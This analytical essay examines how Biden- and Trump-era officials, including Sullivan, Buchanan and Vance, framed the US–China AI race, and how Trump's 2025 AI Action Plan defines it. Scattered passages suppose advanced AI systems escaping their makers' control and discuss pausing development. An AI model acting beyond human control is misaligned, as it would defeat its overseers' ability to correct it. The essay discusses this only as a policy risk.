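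The most alarming lines in that article are the journalists' own. They wrote that the AI race made the Manhattan Project look tiny and was "potentially existential", and that "there won't be one winner" because each side would soon match the other's advances through research or spying. Quoting these lines as Sullivan's views makes him sound more frightened and fatalistic than his recorded words do. All three of the harms he listed could happen even if the United States were firmly ahead. The article reports that he urged Trump to seek a global framework for AI with Xi Jinping, similar to the agreements on nuclear weapons.

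The same Axios article reported that Biden's senior people were "unusually blunt in private", and that every background conversation came back to keeping China from getting ahead. Ethics, misinformation and jobs mattered, but "nothing else matters, they basically said". This is hard to reconcile with two years of public speeches. It is weak evidence on its own, because it is a paraphrase of unnamed officials by reporters who tend to dramatize, but it does suggest that Harris's London speech described only some of the administration's motives.

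Sullivan also recounted a disagreement with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump's transition. Andreessen had publicly called his talks with the Biden administration "absolutely horrifying" and feared that officials would stifle AI start-ups. As Sullivan remembered it, Andreessen had told him to focus less exclusively on dangers and more on whether the world's AI applications would run on American technology or another country's. Sullivan thought this "a very fair point". The argument concerns markets and influence, and it doesn't depend on anyone building AGI.

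### Eight possible worlds

A year after leaving office, Sullivan worked these concerns into a system. In the journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people who disagree about AI policy usually disagree about facts they haven't stated. Tal Feldman, his co-author, is a law student who had built AI systems for the government. They reduce the hidden assumptions to three questions:

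- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", brilliant at some tasks, poor at others, and subject to limits for a long while?
- Can a country that falls behind catch up easily, by theft, imitation or clever use of older chips, or does the frontier depend on hardware, data and skills that are hard to reproduce?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or does it mean to copy American breakthroughs and spread them cheaply?

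Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds, and each world needs a different policy. The last column summarizes what the article implies about the value of being ahead.

| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | Main policy for Washington | What a lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls to the limit; work with China against loss of control | Lasting, perhaps permanent |
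| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Guard the frontier, slow down where safety requires it, reassure allies | Dominance, with no guarantee that it lasts |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively; strengthen cyber, biological and military defenses | Short, though being behind is dangerous |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to block others or to build defenses; invest in robotics | A fleeting window |
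| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Long-term industrial policy, fast adoption, continued chip controls | Valuable but not final |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and broad prosperity; spread systems selectively | Comfortable |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Get American systems into other countries first, some of them open-source | Brief; wide adoption matters more |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default, as in the contest over 5G | Mostly commercial |

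A lead could decide the contest only in the first two worlds. In the third and fourth, superintelligence arrives but rivals can copy it, so the first country has only a head start. Sullivan and Feldman write at one point that if superintelligence is coming, "even a narrow lead could prove decisive", but their own scenarios show that this also requires that the follower can't catch up. The third question is less about whether a lead is decisive than about who is likely to hold it.

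Even in World One, the article treats the argument that self-improving AI would make catching up "effectively impossible" as a limiting case and doesn't assume it. If the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following. If China did, Washington "would need to be ready to manage and mitigate the harms". That phrase is surprisingly calm for the article's worst case, and it assumes the American government could still manage things. In World Two, where the United States is alone at the top, the article predicts that China would start racing "overnight" once it saw superintelligence working.

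The paper discusses the danger from AI itself more than Biden's speeches did. In World One, both countries would want to avoid loss of control, and the paper considers an agreement to limit development while safety work catches up. It argues that such an agreement would be fragile, because each side could gain so much by breaking it. It presents a deal as somewhat more feasible in World Three, where both governments would fear that superintelligence might reach terrorists or rogue states.

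Sullivan and Feldman attach no probabilities to the eight worlds and don't say which one they think they live in. They advise officials to pick a most likely case, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worlds in which the country is most exposed, above all World One. Very strict chip controls are right for World One, close to useless in World Three if China has built its own chips, and possibly harmful in World Seven, so any argument for or against them depends on which world the person making it expects.

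Sullivan made such a bet himself in office. The Wire China's interview *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes his doctrine as staying several generations ahead in semiconductors and AI while strongly protecting a small number of critical technologies. That policy works best where catching up is hard. Later evidence on that point is mixed. Kahl's estimate of a six-month gap between the best models suggests that catching up is fairly easy, but China's much smaller share of computing power suggests that it may get harder. If Kyle Chan is right that Beijing cares more about using AI than about AGI, that would rule out half the cases in the table.

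### Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein

Sullivan left the arrival of superintelligence as an open question, but Ben Buchanan was more willing to commit himself. On 4 March 2025, six weeks after the administration ended, Buchanan appeared on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, in an episode titled *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Klein began by describing a strange couple of months in which one person after another from AI laboratories and government had told him that AGI was close.

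Buchanan largely agreed. He expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, quite likely during Trump's term, which runs until January 2029. He disliked the term AGI and wasn't sure that AI would fully meet the usual definition within four years, but he thought it would come close enough for the label to fit. His doubts about the term do little to weaken the forecast, because military planners would have to respond to a system that equals experts in most fields even if it fails at a few tasks that an average person finds easy.

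Buchanan argued for American leadership because such systems would bring large economic, military and intelligence capabilities. He thought it fundamental to national security that the United States develop them first. He cited John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech on going to the Moon, in which Kennedy said that space could become a place of peace or a new theatre of war, and that America could help decide which only if it held a leading position. Buchanan believed the same was true of AI. He added that this left room to work with other countries on safety, including China.

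This argument is that whoever leads can shape how everyone uses the technology, and that the United States would lose that influence if it came second. The analogy with space suggests that a lead isn't final, since the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first human being into orbit and the Americans still reached the Moon first. Given the capabilities he was predicting, Buchanan may well have feared something less reversible, but he argued to Klein that coming second would be a strategic loss.

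Klein pressed Buchanan hardest on what officials had done to prepare, if they believed all this. "We were building a foundation for something that was coming," Buchanan answered. He said it would not arrive during their time in office, and that the next team would have to deal with it as a matter of national security and "American economic strength and prosperity". Klein found this frustrating. He said conversations about AI policy always start from the idea that perhaps the most transformative technology in history is two or three years away, but the answers become vague when somebody asks what to do about it.

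Buchanan argued in his defense that a person can see a technology coming without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028, and that governments should understand what they are regulating before they act. In the meantime, he said, they should take steps that make sense in any case, such as the chip controls and new institutions like the AI Safety Institute. This argument has some merit, and it resembles Sullivan's aim of preparing for every point on the spectrum. It also means that the government's answer to the arrival of AGI was largely to slow China down and ask American companies to cooperate. Timothy B. Lee's response in Understanding AI, *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, observed that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, but that it is unclear what that would involve.

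According to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, Sullivan convened an exercise in the Situation Room in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI widely known. Officials from several agencies worked through possible courses of an AI race with China, from trade wars to real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI", and how the government should respond. The word "possibly" is the journalist's, so it is unclear how much the exercise dealt with AGI, if at all. In the fuller text at Techyes, Sullivan admits that his team "did not factor in the possibility" that the United States would loosen its own export controls.

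### Were they franker after leaving office?

Biden's circle talked publicly about frontier models, safety and strategic competitors while in office, and about AGI, superintelligence and a second Manhattan Project after leaving. If the 2022 exercise covered AGI even briefly, officials had the idea in mind during the two years when their principals' speeches left it out. Buchanan's remark about a foundation also implies that he already expected AGI while helping to write policy that never used the term.

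Another possible explanation is that the evidence changed. The people who came to Klein had recently changed their estimates, and Buchanan may have too. He said in March 2025 that AGI was three years away, but he may not have believed that in October 2023. Buchanan and Sullivan also have an interest in defending their records. Buchanan describes the administration's modest steps as a foundation, and Sullivan still argues for controls that he put in place.

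In October 2024, Sullivan declined to say whether AI progress would continue or level off. In January 2026, he and Feldman built the same uncertainty into the first question of their scheme, and half of the worlds in it do not include superintelligence. He expressed this view to soldiers while in office and to foreign-policy readers afterward, so he probably believes it. His later writing is more explicit about consequences but no more certain about the future. Sullivan (2026), *The Tech High Ground*, calls technology the central front in the competition with China and compares it to the naval rivalry of Athens and Sparta and to the space race. It includes semiconductors and biotechnology on that front alongside AI, which suggests he does not believe that AI alone would settle everything.

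Buchanan does seem to have spoken more frankly after leaving the White House. He gave a date for AGI within Trump's term, which is a specific claim that could turn out to be wrong. Biden and Harris made no comparable forecast in their speeches while he was an adviser there.

### Did they take the companies' word for it?

Critics of Ezra Klein's interview with Buchanan made the more basic complaint that Washington had absorbed its expectations from the industry it was supposed to oversee. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI makes the race seem to have a momentum of its own and gives governments an excuse to ignore what existing AI is doing to people. The institute says the government acted as "chief enabler" of American companies in their race to AGI under both Biden and Trump, and it cites the interview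 in support. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of the industry's forecasts, agrees that AGI will matter enormously when it comes but thinks Klein declared it imminent "with too much certainty".

In a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away*, Klein pointed out that Buchanan does not work for an AI lab and so is "not being paid by the big A.I. labs" to say that the technology is coming. This answers the crudest suspicion, that Buchanan was selling something, but it doesn't show where his beliefs came from. An official without a financial stake can still get most of his information from people who have one. AI was a fairly small part of Sullivan's job for most of his four years, and he met the leaders of all the frontier labs, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI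 Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*.

The charge fits some members of the circle better than others. In a London speech, Harris made the same argument about present harms as AI Now, and she accused technology companies of putting profit before safety. Sullivan heard the laboratories' forecasts but still thought progress might plateau. Of the three, only Buchanan adopted a timetable close to the industry's. Even he could reply, without relying on anyone's forecast, that a government that prepares for AGI too early wastes some effort, while one that waits for certainty may have no time left to prepare. The weakness of that reply is that, in practice, preparation included helping American companies move faster, which they were already asking for.

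## What has Vice President Vance said, from the Paris speech to 2026?

JD Vance has described AI competition with China as a matter of markets, weapons and American freedom. His level of alarm has varied over time, with no steady trend. He came closest to calling a Chinese lead an existential threat in May 2025, but two months later he was treating China mainly as a business rival.

### The Paris speech

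At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, Vance told other governments how the new administration would approach AI. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago" (Vance 2025, *Remarks*). He was referring to the British summit of 2023, which Harris had attended.

He then listed four priorities:

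1. American AI should remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States should be the partner of choice for other countries and their businesses.
2. Governments should avoid excessive regulation, which could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
3. AI should stay free of ideological bias, and American AI should not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship".
4. AI should create jobs for American workers.

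Only the first priority compares the United States with other countries, and it is about winning customers. Vance said the country already had every part of the "full AI stack", from chip design to applications. He promised that companies would build the most powerful systems in America, with American chips.

He spent much of the speech on Europe, complaining about the European Union's rules on online content and data protection and about allies that were losing their factories and reliable power. He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also told the leaders to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect it from competitors. That is sensible advice, but it also gives governments a reason to dismiss any warning from the industry, including a justified one.

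On jobs, Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers were missing the point. He gave little evidence beyond saying that almost all of the most immediate uses of AI, from law to manufacturing, supplement people's work.

### What he said about hostile regimes

In Paris, Vance spoke of "hostile foreign adversaries" and "authoritarian regimes" without naming China. He accused them of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and said that some had stolen AI and used it for military purposes, spying and propaganda. He said they also exported cheap, subsidized technology, from security cameras to 5G equipment, and warned that buying it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

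Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and to keep adversaries from obtaining "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". This was his strongest language about a rival's AI, but he didn't say which capabilities he meant.

In all of these accusations, the hostile regime is behind or level with its rivals in AI, stealing what others have developed and winning customers with low prices. Vance told the summit what he thought China was doing while behind, but he did not say what it would do if it led. The dependence he described is a strategic loss, mainly for the countries that buy Chinese equipment. Sullivan had voiced much the same fear four months earlier.

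Vance ended with a story about the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. During his visit he had held Lafayette's sword, which made him think of weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty in the right ones. He said that if countries held themselves back on AI, the damage would go beyond growth and share prices to "the very future of the project" that Lafayette had helped the American founders begin, presumably free self-government. The danger he described was that Western countries would be too timid. He didn't say that the American republic might fall, or that a rival would bring it down.

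The comparison with a sword doesn't account for loss of control, because an escaped AI system would act against its holder's wishes, which a sword cannot do. Vance said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but he didn't discuss loss of control or mention AGI or superintelligence.

### How others heard it

Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement. Vance had all but accused China of weaponizing AI, yet China signed the statement, according to Adamson and Madhani (2025) in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*.

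American conservatives liked the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a "full-throated rejection" of cautious European-style regulation. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, read the speech as a warning to the European Union, the big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, focused more on Vance's promise about theft. Because Vance had mentioned AI technologies separately from chips, Brundage concluded in *Emergency blog post* that Vance presumably meant protecting model weights or the secret algorithms and code behind them. Brundage called security in some respects "the new safety", because people had neglected it for too long and both parties could support it. People who worry about AGI want the same protection, since a thief who copied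 a very capable model could remove its safeguards and erase the American lead.

### Naming China

Five weeks later, Vance did name China, before a friendlier audience at the American Dynamism Summit, a gathering of technology founders and investors. Its hosts included Marc Andreessen, the investor who had urged Sullivan to focus less exclusively on AI's dangers.

In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (Vance, 2025), he used shipbuilding to introduce his point about AI. During the Second World War, American yards built three Liberty cargo ships every two days. The country now builds about five commercial ships a year, or 0.1 percent of the world's total. He said one Chinese state-owned firm had built more commercial ships in the previous year than the United States had since the war. He asked whether the Chinese regime would "pass up on the opportunity to use AI"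 to undermine its rivals, and thought the answer was obvious.

He also argued that a country can lose its lead by moving manufacturing abroad. American companies had assumed they could keep design at home, he said, but the places that did the manufacturing became good at design too. If the same is true of AI, China's strength in factories, robots and energy could eventually bring it to the frontier, although Vance didn't take the argument that far.

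Vance's remedy makes the loss sound recoverable. He promised a "great American industrial comeback" through tariffs, tax cuts, cheaper energy and less immigration. If the country can win back industries it lost over 40 years, it could presumably also recover from second place in AI. An economic setback fits best of the four readings, though he also tied industrial decline to national security.

### The interview with Ross Douthat

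In May 2025, while in Rome for the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV, Vance gave an interview to the conservative columnist Ross Douthat, which The New York Times published as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Douthat mentioned that his previous guest had predicted imminent doom from AI. That guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence while the United States and China race each other. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on" but hadn't listened to the podcast.

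Vance played down AI's economic dangers and worried more about lonely teenagers who come to prefer chatbots to people. He also said the world could "very soon" have no cybersecurity and no safe bank accounts, and that AI might cause trouble in space that left communications systems hostile or useless.

These fears resemble what Graylin hears in Washington about the owner of a superintelligence, but Vance did not mention an owner. The collapse he described could come from China, criminals or the AI itself.

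Douthat's last question on the subject was whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be "getting out of control in some way". He excluded the "ultimate Skynet scenario" (Skynet is the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films) and suggested that an "arms race" might make pausing difficult. Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether China would keep going if the United States paused, "and then we find ourselves all enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

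Vance conceded more here than he had in Paris. He accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that AI might get out of control and that a government might need to pause it. He also admitted that he didn't know whether his own government could do so. That admission was probably sincere, since it makes the administration look bad.

Vance objected to the US pausing AI development alone. He asked what China would do and didn't claim to know the answer. A pause by both countries would address his objection, but he neither proposed one nor ruled it out.

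"Enslaved" is the strongest word Vance has used about a Chinese lead in AI. It describes a rival with better AI ending American freedom, which is an existential threat to the American state, though not to humanity. He didn't say how better AI would let China enslave Americans. He also phrased it as a question in an unscripted conversation, so it expresses a fear rather than a prediction.

Vance's reasoning has a gap, because Douthat had asked about AI that people can't control and Vance answered with the danger of China having more powerful AI. If advanced systems tend to escape their makers, a Chinese laboratory that raced ahead during an American pause might lose control too, and Beijing could not then use its AI to dominate anyone. For Vance's fear to come true, China would have to keep control of its systems where American developers had failed, which could happen if the fault lay in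 one company's model or if Chinese engineers found a solution. But the more general the danger, the less China would gain by carrying on. Vance also didn't say what would happen if neither country paused, which in Douthat's hypothetical would leave both building systems they were losing control of.

Right after this answer, Vance said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on the changes AI would bring. He thought the Catholic Church was, and he hoped the new pope would take on the task.

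### Encouraging or alarming?

People who write about AI safety drew opposite conclusions from the exchange. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, was pleasantly surprised. He thought it fair to refuse a unilateral pause if the stakes are high and the race is close. He understood Vance to be willing to pause if it was necessary and China did the same, and he accepted this as an "opening bid". He also pointed to an alternative described in "AI 2027", in which the United States first builds a lead large enough to allow a pause. Others who shared his view thought it remarkable that a vice president had not dismissed a pause at once, given that Washington had wanted to beat China in every new technology for about a decade before the scenario appeared.

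The critics thought "AI 2027" had backfired. It was meant to make officials take the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously, but Vance seemed to have come away from it thinking about the race with China. The critics argued that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose to beat China, and that anyone who wanted to make them more opposed to regulation would present the choice that way.

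Zvi and the critics both read too much into Vance's answer. Zvi credits Vance with a conditional offer he never made. The critics blame the scenario for the talk of an arms race, but Douthat brought up the phrase. Vance's later remarks give the critics somewhat more support, because within two months he was attacking excessive caution again.

The group behind "AI 2027" has since made a proposal that bears on his question. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Such a delay might ease the fear that one country will end up at another's mercy, but it would also require the United States to give up some of the dominance Vance wants.

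### "Winning the AI Race"

In July 2025, the month the White House published the Action Plan, Vance was interviewed at an event called "Winning the AI Race" by *All-In*, a technology podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. In All-In's transcript, he described Paris as a chance to "plant our flag" against what he called the "safetyism" of the Biden administration and many Europeans. He acknowledged that AI causes problems, naming consumer protection and data privacy, but argued that countries too frightened to embrace the technology would get the worst of the problems and none of the benefits.

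He now called China "our biggest economic competitor". He said its technology industry was the only one even "sort of knocking on the door of America", and that if it caught up because Americans had overregulated themselves, they should blame their own leaders. He wanted the world to build on an American "technology stack", meaning the chips, software and models that a country adopts together. He considered China a useful benchmark but warned that too much comparison with it could become "a crutch".

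When the hosts asked whether American companies should sell to China, Vance supported selling many products but not "our very best stuff", because Chinese firms might steal it. He described this as a problem of trade and intellectual property. A government that feared enslavement would presumably want to hold back its best technology too, but it would be unlikely to describe the problem that way.

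Vance also told a story that gave the technology stack a strategic purpose. The leader of a small allied country had suggested to him an alternative to NATO outside Europe, in which members would share American technology and some weapons. Vance liked the idea of a "team America", though he hadn't yet discussed it with Trump. He said that poorer countries were discovering that Chinese money can bring "debt servitude" and a kind of colonial control. The servitude he described falls on China's customers, who can still change suppliers. Most of what he said at this event fits a view of the stakes as an economic setback, with some strategic loss if allies drift toward Beijing.

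### Muskets and M-16s

Vance gave a figure for the American lead in a radio interview with Glenn Beck, the conservative co-founder of Blaze Media. The Blaze's *Full pedal to the metal* says the interview took place on a Thursday but gives no date, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the conversation with Douthat.

He told Beck that the United States was ahead, but that "no one who says we're way ahead should be believed". He put the lead at 12 months, "maybe two years", in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. In November 2025, Kahl estimated a lead of about six months, but he was comparing the best models. The two figures don't contradict each other, because a country can have much better chips and data centers than its rival but only slightly better models.

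Vance then warned that if the United States let China catch up, it might "never, ever have an edge" in AI again. He was thinking of weapons, and said AI could help China develop new ones and make its missiles far more accurate. He didn't want to meet China on a future battlefield where "we have the muskets, and the Chinese have the M-16s".

This is his clearest statement that a lead could be decisive, because he said outright that the loss might be permanent. Strictly, though, he was talking about the end of an American advantage, which would leave the two countries level. He described the United States as behind only in his remark about muskets.

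In the Beck interview, Vance also didn't explain why the loss would last. If China can close a gap of one or two years, the United States ought to be able to close one later. The usual answer is that self-improving AI would put the leader too far ahead to catch, but Vance talked about missiles, and countries have often copied one another's weapons. His theory about manufacturing might have given him a better reason, because a China that had caught up in AI and also dominated manufacturing could be very hard to overtake.

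### Closer to home in 2026

In 2026 Vance talked more about how companies and governments might use AI on their own people. Early in the year, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, he told Fox News that he was worried about companies using AI to spy on Americans. Okaz also reported that he thought privacy violations and political bias required stricter oversight and legislation, although he had argued against regulation in Paris.

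Vance explained his views at greater length to the podcaster Steven Bartlett on 18 June, in The Diary Of A CEO (2026). He did not expect mass unemployment, but he feared that AI would have the same effects as the Industrial Revolution, when "rich people got way richer" and much of Europe turned to fascism or communism. He doubted that governments could let AI companies accumulate trillions of dollars and then redistribute the money. He preferred to give workers bargaining power from the start, with labor unions as a model.

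His other great worry was surveillance. A friend had described AI to him as "fundamentally a communist technology", because it lets governments and corporations watch people in new ways. He pictured a man who can't buy a beer because of a score some technology executive's algorithm has given him. American politicians often associate this kind of control with China, but Vance's example put an American-style executive in charge, and he didn't mention the race.

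He was also sceptical about the most frightening predictions. He said the heads of AI companies have an incentive to sound "super dystopian", because a product that scares people must work. In Paris he had suspected dominant companies of asking for safety rules to keep out competitors. Either motive may be real, but neither determines whether a particular warning is true. Kokotajlo had also left the industry before he wrote the scenario that Vance read.

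The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026), published three days after the interview, found it unclear how his ideas might become policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a well-considered plan for AI's effects on workers.

In 2026, Vance told graduates of the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines", according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). This would limit what armed forces should delegate to AI, whether the United States was ahead of China or behind. The limit is hard to reconcile with "full pedal to the metal", the phrase he used with Beck, if an enemy's machines decide faster than American officers can.

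In September he told Bryce Crawford, a Christian podcaster, that he sensed "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. He gave the example of a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, and called asking AI for marriage advice "kind of satanic". Axios noted how much this differed in tone from the administration's support for deregulation and data centers. He was objecting to people treating machines as persons, not warning about AI escaping human control.

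### Does he expect AGI?

Vance has not used the term "AGI" in any of these statements, but his remarks about jobs suggest how he might view it. In March, May and July 2025, he told audiences that people in the 1970s expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work. He said banks now employ more tellers than they did then, with better pay and more interesting tasks. In July he added that productivity would be soaring if robots were taking all the jobs, but that it was flat.

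The argument works for a machine that does one part of a job, but not for AGI, which by definition could do both the teller's old tasks and the new ones. Zvi made this objection to the Douthat interview and asked how self-driving trucks could fail to reduce the number of truck drivers. Flat productivity in 2025 is also weak evidence about systems that nobody had built yet.

Vance therefore seems to expect powerful tools rather than a general substitute for human workers. Vance agreed when Douthat observed that he was predicting fairly slow change. That makes his darker remarks about China harder to explain, because an AI strong enough to enslave the United States should also be able to do an accountant's job. He may think that AI will transform war and espionage much sooner than office work. This is possible, since running a business takes thousands of successes rather than the one needed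 to break into a computer network. But he hasn't said so, and he may not have considered the two views together.

### A change of view or a change of audience?

| Statement | Audience | What a Chinese lead would cost | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | Foreign leaders and executives | Not stated; buyers of Chinese technology lose their independence | Strategic loss, mainly for other countries |
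| American Dynamism Summit, March 2025 | Founders and investors | Industry, and the security that depends on it | Economic setback |
| Douthat, May 2025 | *New York Times* audience | American freedom | Existential stake for the American state, from a rival's AI |
| "Winning the AI Race", July 2025 | Technology industry | Customers, and some allies | Economic setback |
| Beck, undated | Conservative radio audience | Military superiority, perhaps for good | Decisive lead |
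| Bartlett, June 2026 | General podcast audience | Not discussed | None |
| Air Force Academy, 2026 | New officers | Not discussed in the reported line | None |
| Crawford, September 2026 | Christian podcast audience | Not discussed in the reported remarks | None |

Vance more likely held several concerns about China at once than changed his mind twice between March and July 2025. Different occasions brought out different concerns: Beck asked who was ahead, the *All-In* hosts asked about trade, and Douthat asked about AI out of control. A wish to flatter each audience explains less of the variation. Vance spoke of enslavement to readers of *The New York Times*, who he joked to Douthat don't like him, and gave technology investors the mildest version of his views.

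Vance made his two most alarming claims about China in unscripted interviews. His two prepared speeches of 2025 were vague about the consequences of a Chinese lead or suggested that the US could recover from it. The interviews commit the government to less, but they may be closer to what he thinks. He made each claim only once, whereas he repeated his optimism about jobs almost everywhere. That optimism looks like a settled belief, while he seems to take the fear of permanent defeat seriously without having worked it out.

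Vance's attention to surveillance and inequality in 2026 looks more like a real change, at least in emphasis. In Paris he had already complained about large companies using AI to control what people think, but he proposed less regulation as the solution. By 2026 he was talking about unions and stricter oversight. Politics may have encouraged him, since he may one day run for president and Bartlett told him that AI was about as unpopular in the United States as ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

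Vance's answer to Douthat matters more now because he sits on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, where he could raise the possibility of a pause that China joins, which he left open in Rome.

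## What does Trump's AI Action Plan say the race is for?

The Action Plan of July 2025 treats the AI race mainly as a contest to have the largest AI industry and the most foreign customers. It says the winner will set standards and gain wealth and military strength. It never mentions AGI, and it says little about what the United States would lose by coming second or whether it could recover.

### The order that made dominance the goal

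Trump set the plan's goal six months before his advisers published it. He revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order made it national policy to maintain and extend American "global AI dominance", and gave three purposes for doing so: national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing.

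Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered this goal. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda.

Trump's order doesn't define dominance or name a competitor. Elsewhere he writes of "leadership", the word Biden's officials preferred. Dominance is a more demanding aim because it requires others to adapt, whereas a country can lead by just a few months. The order's policy is to "sustain" dominance, which implies that the United States was already dominant in January 2025.

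Trump kept some of Biden's AI policy at first. Biden had signed an order on AI infrastructure in his last week in office, and Trump didn't revoke it until 23 July 2025, the day he released the Action Plan, according to the notes to the US Code at CounselStack.

### What the introduction promises

Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the plan, Rubio in his second job as national security adviser. CSET describes it as a 23-page document that covers a wide range of topics. The White House had received more than 10,000 public comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The plan is mostly recommendations, but Trump signed three executive orders on the same day, on AI exports, data center permits and "woke AI" in government.

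The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from Trump, who says that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power" and that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Kahl estimated that the best Chinese models were about six months behind, which would mean China was already challenging that dominance. Trump also says the country must "achieve" this dominance, which suggests that the US doesn't have it yet, although in his January order he spoke of sustaining it.

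On the next page, the three officials write that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They don't define "ecosystem", but the rest of the plan suggests they mean chips, data centers, models and applications, along with the businesses and governments that use them. The claim also appears in *AI Action Plan*, a summary on the government's website, but with the vaguer word "security" in place of "military".

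In the plan, the country with the "largest" AI industry wins, and the country in second place still has a big AI industry of its own. This differs from the argument from self-improving AI, according to which a laboratory with few customers could win everything by reaching AGI first.

The officials compare the contest to the space race, which they say the United States won. The goal of that race was to land people on the Moon, but the plan names no comparable goal for AI. After losing the race to the Moon, the Soviet Union built space stations, and between 2011 and 2020 American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian rockets. The comparison is therefore weak support for the idea that a lead in AI would be permanent.

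The plan's introduction describes the benefits of winning at length. It predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, and cites the deciphering of ancient scrolls. Its only mention of defeat is that the opportunity is "ours to seize, or to lose".

The plan also promises that AI will complement Americans' work instead of replacing it, which is Vance's view too. But its recommendations allow for the possibility that AI will replace some workers. They include money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and a research hub that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels".

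### Which words are missing

The plan refers six times to dominance in AI or technology. Excluding the table of contents, it uses "China" twice and "Chinese" three times. It does not use the words "AGI", "superintelligence" or "existential".

The plan mentions China twice and uses the word "Chinese" three times, but none of these references describes China reaching the AI frontier first. One mention of China says that the country quickly expanded its power grid while American capacity stagnated. The other tells the Commerce Department to study whether models from the People's Republic of China repeat Communist Party talking points. Two of the uses of "Chinese" concern Chinese influence in international bodies, and the third is in the name of the Chinese Communist Party.

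Readers took the unnamed rival to be China. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarized the policy as keeping American supremacy "in the race with China", and the R Street Institute put "Beat China" in its headline. They are surely right about which country the White House had in mind, since the plan often mentions "adversaries" and "rivals". But the plan does not describe what China would do if it won.

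The plan comes closest to discussing AGI in a short passage on research. It says that large language models changed the science of AI and that "future breakthroughs may similarly transform what is possible". It says Americans should make those breakthroughs and recommends investing in the most promising research. It doesn't suggest that any single breakthrough would end the race.

The plan sets goals for "near-term execution", which may partly explain why it does not discuss AGI. But four months earlier, Buchanan had forecast something close to AGI during Trump's term. Officials who shared his forecast would have had reason to discuss AGI even in a near-term plan.

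### A contest for customers

The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, recommends removing regulations, funding science and getting companies and agencies to use AI. The second covers data centers, chip factories and electricity, and its slogan is "Build, Baby, Build!" The third deals with diplomacy, exports and the protection of American technology.

*America's AI Action Plan* opens its first pillar by saying that the United States must have the most powerful AI systems in the world and must also lead in applying them. It identifies slow adoption by large organizations as the main obstacle today. The web edition says more directly that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth".

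The third pillar applies the same thinking abroad, proposing that the United States export its "full AI technology stack", from hardware to standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance. The plan calls failing to meet foreign demand an "unforced error" that would send those countries to America's rivals. Janet Egan of CNAS (2025) reads this as a deliberate shift from restricting American technology to promoting it, and says the plan makes that technology's spread a "cornerstone" of American leadership.

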